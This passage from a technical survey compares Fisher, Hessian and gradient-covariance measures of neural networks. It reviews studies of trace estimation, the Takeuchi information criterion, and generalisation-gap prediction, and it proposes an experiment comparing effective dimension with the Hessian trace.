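| $C$ replaces $F$ in the calculation of ED | Unaffected | Can depend on a few badly fitted examples | Unpredictable |

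## Experiments that set Fisher and Hessian measures side by side

Several studies have computed Fisher and Hessian quantities on the same networks. Studies of large networks mostly compare traces, because computing a trace takes much less memory than storing the full matrix. When the network is small, a study can also compare the full matrices, or compare a count of active directions with a trace.

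### Gradient covariance and Hessian traces on ImageNet

Zandonati and colleagues designed FIT to predict which layers of a network tolerate coarse rounding. For each layer, it multiplies the trace of a matrix by the squared rounding error, much as HAWQ does with the Hessian trace. FIT stands for "Fisher Information Trace", but the labels come from the dataset, so the matrix is the gradient covariance $C$. Its trace is the average squared length of the per-example gradients, so computing it requires no second derivatives.

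They compared this trace with Hutchinson's estimate of the Hessian trace, layer by layer, in four ImageNet classifiers. The two were very similar in three of the networks. In Inception-V3 they differed by a roughly constant factor, which preserves the ranking of its layers but would distort a comparison with another network. The table gives the variance of a single estimate relative to the trace and the time the estimate took, both with batches of 32 images.

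| Network | Variance, $C$ | Variance, $H$ | Time, $C$ | Time, $H$ | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.15 | 1.09 | 48 ms | 187 ms | 28 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.31 | 6.91 | 152 ms | 639 ms | 94 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.24 | 4.81 | 59 ms | 2,574 ms | 894 |
| Inception-V3 | 0.43 | 13.62 | 235 ms | 905 ms | 122 |

The speed-up is the ratio of the variances multiplied by the ratio of the computation times, because halving the variance halves the number of estimates needed. The variance of the $C$ trace is 7 to 32 times lower, although the paper describes it as orders of magnitude lower.

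The close match between $C$ and $H$ may not hold for networks that have memorised their training data. ImageNet classifiers like those tested usually still misclassify some training images. In a network that gives every training label a probability of 0.985, $C$ is 67 times smaller than $F$, as calculated earlier. The ranking of layers could stay the same despite such a change in scale, but a comparison between two networks would be unreliable if one fitted its data more closely than the other.

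Zandonati and colleagues also tested whether FIT predicts accuracy after rounding. They ran four studies on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 100 small convolutional networks at randomly chosen precisions. The rank correlation between FIT and final accuracy ranged from 0.77 to 0.90. The squared rounding error without the traces reached 0.60 to 0.85, so including them raised the correlation by 0.03 to 0.20. The team left out a Hessian version because they considered it equivalent to the part of FIT that covers the weights. The experiment therefore doesn't show which of the two traces predicts accuracy better.

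### Traces through the training of a language model

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) studies how the parts of a small language model specialise during training. The model has two layers of attention heads, which pass information from earlier words to later ones, but none of the fully connected layers that such models usually contain. The researchers mainly used the local learning coefficient, which they estimated for one head at a time. They also tracked the Hessian trace, the Fisher trace and the Hessian rank for comparison.

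The Fisher trace largely followed the Hessian trace but was noisier, which Wang and colleagues attribute to their method of estimating it. On ImageNet the Hessian estimates were noisier, so the noise depends on the estimator at least as much as on the matrix. The agreement between the traces is informative because attention is not piecewise linear, so the argument that $F$ and $H$ have equal traces in ReLU networks does not apply.

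The Hessian trace and the learning coefficient rose and fell together while the model learned common word pairs and then longer phrases, and again as training converged. They matched less reliably in the middle of training, when some attention heads learned to attend to the previous word and others to continue repeated sequences. The Hessian rank was hard to estimate and did not clearly reflect these stages of training.

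### Natural-gradient and ordinary training

*NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD* (Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2024) compares the Hessian trace with the learning coefficient under two training methods. Ordinary gradient descent steps along the negative gradient. Natural gradient descent first multiplies the gradient by the inverse of $F$, which lengthens the step in directions that hardly affect the predictions. The researchers added a multiple of the identity matrix to $F$ before inverting it, because the smallest eigenvalues of $F$ are close to zero.

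They trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and estimated the Hessian trace and the learning coefficient after every epoch. Natural-gradient training produced higher values of both. Within a training run, however, the coefficient levelled off while the trace kept falling. Increasingly confident predictions could explain this, since they can shrink the trace of a cross-entropy loss by a large factor without making any direction inactive.

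A further experiment gives better evidence that the training method affects the learning coefficient. Saghir and colleagues trained a network by ordinary gradient descent until the coefficient stabilised, then continued from the same weights with either ordinary or natural gradient descent. The coefficient often rose under natural gradient descent, while under ordinary gradient descent it stayed level or rose more slowly. Raising the learning rate of ordinary gradient descent did not make the coefficient rise. Adding a larger multiple of the identity to the Fisher matrix, which makes the natural gradient more like the ordinary one, lowered the coefficient.

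These follow-up tests concern the learning coefficient, not the trace. The paper treats both as measures of effective dimension, but a higher trace can also mean less confident predictions or a different balance between layers. Comparing the methods at the same epoch does not rule this out, because their training losses may differ.

### How closely the whole matrices agree

Thomas and colleagues shrank the images of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) to 7 × 7 grey pixels so they could compute $F$, $H$ and $C$ exactly. They used logistic regression, fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers, and two small convolutional networks. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of training images (5,000 to 50,000). They trained each network for 750,000 steps and took measurements every 75,000.

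They compared the matrices in two ways. The ratio of two traces gives the difference in scale. The cosine between two matrices gives the difference in direction:

$$\cos(A,B)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(A^\top B)}{\|A\|\,\|B\|},$$

which is 1 when one matrix is a positive multiple of the other. Early in training, $H$ pointed in a different direction from both $F$ and $C$. The three soon became closely aligned. The traces of $F$ and $H$ were also close, but $C$ was larger. The distance between $F$ and $C$ could stay large even when the training loss was low.

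If $C$ were an exact multiple of $F$, both would give the same ED, because trace normalisation would cancel the constant factor. But a high cosine between them is weak evidence that they are proportional, because the cosine depends on products of eigenvalues and the largest dominate it. The earlier pair of spectra both have ten eigenvalues of 10, with the other ninety at 0.01 in one and zero in the other. If two matrices with these spectra have the same eigenvectors, their cosine differs from 1 by less than one part in 200,000, but their EDs at $\kappa=868$ are 43.5 and 13.4.

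### The Takeuchi criterion

The Hessian says nothing about how much a finite training set differs from the full population of data, which is the reason a generalisation gap exists at all. The Takeuchi information criterion, which the statistician Kei Takeuchi proposed in 1976, adds this information through $C$. It estimates the expected gap as

$$\text{gap}\approx\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}C)}{n}.$$

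Let $\theta^*$ minimise the expected loss on new data and $\hat\theta$ minimise the average loss on $n$ training examples. At $\theta^*$ the gradient of the training loss is not exactly zero, because the sample is finite. Its covariance is $C/n$. Minimising the training loss moves the parameters by about $-H^{-1}$ times this gradient, which raises the expected loss by

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top H(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\big]\approx\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}C)}{2n}.$$

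The same move lowers the training loss by an equal amount, and the two changes add up to the gap.

If $H$ and $C$ have the same eigenvectors, each direction contributes its gradient variance divided by its curvature. A direction with variance 100 and curvature 100 adds 1, and so does one with variance 1 and curvature 1. At a given variance, a flatter direction adds more to the predicted gap because the training data constrain the parameter less. When $H=C$, every direction adds 1 and the predicted gap is $d/n$, as in the older Akaike criterion. Rescaling the layers of a network changes $H$ and $C$ in the same way at a minimum, so the predicted gap stays the same as long as $H$ is invertible.

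$H$ is nearly singular in a neural network, so Thomas and colleagues inverted it only along the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues exceeded a fixed fraction of the largest. They first trained a network with one hidden layer on 2,000 SVHN images, varying its width and then the share of random labels. The Takeuchi estimate followed the generalization gap more closely than either the Akaike criterion or the sensitivity of the loss to the input did.

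Across the wider collection of architectures, datasets and settings, the Takeuchi criterion tracked the gap very well, while the Hessian trace had a much weaker relationship with it. Replacing $H$ with $F$ in the criterion made almost no difference. The ratio $\mathrm{tr}\,C/\mathrm{tr}\,F$, which takes less compute, worked best when the gap was large.

The ratio of traces leaves out the number of active directions. If $C=cF$ for some constant $c$, then $\mathrm{tr}(F^{-1}C)$ on the invertible directions is $c$ times their number, but the ratio is only $c$. (The paper gives the ratio as $cd$, which is a slip.)

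In these comparisons, both matrices were computed from test images. Anyone with labelled test images can measure the gap directly, so the results are better evidence that the Takeuchi criterion explains the gap than that it can predict the gap from training data.

### Where the criterion stops working

In *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) tested the criterion on more than 5,000 trained networks across 12 architectures and four datasets. They expected it to work near the *neural tangent kernel regime*, in which a network is so wide that its weights barely move during training and its output stays almost linear in them. They used the number of parameters per training example as a rough guide to how close a network is to this regime.

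The larger networks required approximations such as $\mathrm{tr}\,C/\mathrm{tr}\,F$. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between this ratio and the generalisation gap for selected settings. TinyMNIST is MNIST with smaller images. Skip connections carry a layer's input past that layer to a later one.

| Network and data | Parameters per example | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers, TinyMNIST | 0.02 | −0.63 |
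| Three layers with skip connections, TinyMNIST | 0.02 | −0.19 |
| The same, but much wider | 13.9 | 0.83 |
| Six layers, MNIST | 2.5 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-8, CIFAR-10 | 123 | 0.91 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 3,358 | 0.90 |

The ratio-of-traces approximation does not explain the failure in the three-layer network without skip connections, because the correlation was still −0.62 with the full matrices $F$ and $C$. In a two-layer network, the approximation changed the sign of the correlation, from 0.53 with the full matrices to −0.46 with the ratio of traces.

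The number of parameters per example is also only part of the explanation. A three-layer *linear* network, which has no activation functions, reached a correlation of 0.93 on TinyMNIST with skip connections, despite having only 0.02 parameters per example. Without skip connections the correlation was 0.28, but it rose to 0.81 when the researchers trained on 5% of the data. Naganuma and colleagues acknowledge that a high number of parameters per example does not guarantee that a network is in the tangent-kernel regime.

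In the larger experiments, none of $\mathrm{tr}\,H$, $\mathrm{tr}\,F$ and $\mathrm{tr}\,C$ correlated with the gap on its own. The traces of $F$ and $H$ were close, so replacing the Hessian trace with the Fisher trace would not have given a useful predictor.

The theory does not explain the high correlations in the largest networks. The criterion's derivation requires a single minimum at which $H$ is invertible. Naganuma and colleagues argue that this condition holds in the tangent-kernel regime, because the kernel has only positive eigenvalues and shares them with $F$. But the kernel and $F$ share only their non-zero eigenvalues. Over $n$ training examples with ten classes, $F$ has rank at most $10n$, so more than 99% of its eigenvalues are zero in VGG-16.

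Confident errors may be a simpler explanation for part of the correlation. The researchers estimated the criterion on validation images, which the network had not trained on. A network that is confidently wrong about such images has a large $C$, a small $F$ and a high loss on new data. The ratio and the gap would then rise together even if curvature played no part.

### A count that beats the trace

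Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, argue that flatness does predict the generalisation gap if one measures it by a count instead of a trace. They start from a version of the Takeuchi criterion for training with weight decay. A penalty of $\tfrac\alpha2\|\theta\|^2$ adds $\alpha$ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, so the expected gap is roughly

$$\frac1n\,\mathrm{tr}\big[C(H+\alpha I)^{-1}\big].$$

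If $C=H$, this becomes MacKay's count divided by $n$, with the weight decay $\alpha$ as the threshold.

The equality needs two conditions besides an exponential-family loss such as cross-entropy. The network must be calibrated in all its class probabilities, and its errors and its uncertainty must be uncorrelated with the first and second derivatives of its outputs. Together, these conditions give $C=F=H$. Even then, the formula holds only up to an error proportional to $\alpha$, and only as $n$ tends to infinity.

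For networks that are not calibrated, Shoham and colleagues multiply the count by $\mathrm{tr}\,C/\mathrm{tr}\,F$, which restores the factor missing from the ratio of traces. This ratio is roughly the network's squared error divided by its average uncertainty. Training data can reliably provide only the count, because the ratio measured on that data becomes useless once the network overfits. If every correct label has a probability of at least 0.99, squared error divided by uncertainty is at most 0.02, however large the error on new data.

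They tested the count on networks with one or two hidden layers and on a small convolutional network, using the same three 7 × 7 pixel datasets that Thomas and colleagues used. They varied the weight decay, learning rate, batch size and number of training images, and computed each measure from training data alone. The table gives Kendall's $\tau$ between each measure and the gap. Without ties, a $\tau$ of 0.84 means the measure ranks 92% of network pairs correctly, and 0.28 means 64%.

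| Measure | Full $F$ | K-FAC | Diagonal of $F$ only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacKay's count | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| $\tfrac12\log\det(I+F/\alpha)$ | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Trace | 0.28 | | |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.08 | | |

The trace is that of $F$, but it equals the Hessian trace in ReLU networks with cross-entropy, so the result should apply to both. The K-FAC column is mildly encouraging for the large-network experiments of Abbas and colleagues, because K-FAC preserved most of the ranking here, although it can greatly inflate a count.

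However, the comparison favours the two measures that contain $\alpha$. Stronger weight decay usually narrows the gap, and it also lowers both measures by definition. Weight decay varied by a factor of ten million between networks trained on the same number of images. With 10,000 images, $\alpha$ ranged from $10^{-6}$ to $10$. If $F$ had a hundred eigenvalues of 0.01, MacKay's count would fall from 100 to 0.1 over this range, although $F$ and its trace would stay the same. Some of the high correlation may therefore come from $\alpha$ and not from the spectrum. Ranking the networks by $1/\alpha$ alone, or by $\mathrm{tr}\,F/\alpha$, would show how much.

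The paper has a good reply to the layer-rescaling argument of Dinh and colleagues. Rescaling the layers leaves the predictions unchanged but changes the weight-decay penalty, so training with weight decay prevents rescaling from making a network arbitrarily sharp. This also defends the Hessian trace, as long as all the networks being compared were trained with the same penalty.

The log-determinant in the table resembles ED, but its threshold is the weight decay, which changes from network to network, whereas ED uses $1/\kappa$. It also omits trace normalisation. Because of these differences, its correlation of 0.82 can't be treated as a result for ED.

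### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have computed the log-determinant ED and the Hessian trace on the same trained networks. The small networks used by Thomas and colleagues and by Shoham and colleagues would suit such an experiment well. A ReLU network with 49 inputs, $w$ hidden units and ten classes has $60w+10$ parameters. With 70 hidden units, it has 4,210 parameters and its full Fisher matrix takes up about 140 megabytes. With 200 hidden units, the matrix still takes up only 1.2 gigabytes, so there is no reason to approximate it with K-FAC or with labels from the data.

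For each of several widths, researchers could train 160 networks on the same 10,000 images, one for each combination of four weight decays, four pairs of learning rate and batch size, and ten random starts. All the runs should stop at the same training loss. The random-label test of Abbas and colleagues is much easier to pass, so it should be a separate experiment.

The main comparison should rank only networks of equal width, where ED and normalised ED give the same order. A comparison across widths should report separate correlations for ED, normalised ED and $1/d$.

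Networks with equal training loss can still differ in confidence on individual inputs. To control for this, researchers could repeat the measurements after dividing each network's raw scores by a constant, chosen so that the average of $1-\sum_kp_k^2$ is the same for all networks. This leaves every predicted label unchanged. If the Hessian trace predicts the generalization gap before the adjustment but not after it, differences in confidence probably explain most of its predictive power.

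The Fisher matrix should average over the model's own distribution over labels and all the training images. The researchers could compute local ED at the trained weights for several values of $\kappa$, including 173, which corresponds to $n=10{,}000$ and $\gamma=1$. Hutchinson's method would estimate the Hessian trace, which should match the exact Fisher trace in these networks, so a mismatch would mean a coding error or too few random vectors. The comparison should also include MacKay's count at one fixed threshold and the log-determinant without trace normalisation, which separates the effect of the logarithm from that of the normalisation.

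Experiments should test how well each measure predicts the generalisation gap and the average rise in loss when Gaussian noise is added to the weights. The Hessian trace ought to predict the rise in loss better when the noise is small, since that is what it approximates.

Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation, would show how well each measure orders the networks within each width, and a $\tau$ between ED and the trace would show how often the two agree. With 160 networks, two unrelated quantities would usually give a $\tau$ between −0.1 and 0.1. The researchers should also compute $\tau$ for the weight decay, and recompute the other $\tau$ values among networks with the same weight decay. Otherwise the experiment would have the same weakness as the comparison between MacKay's count and the trace.

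Once the exact values exist, the direct test of K-FAC described earlier would take little extra work.
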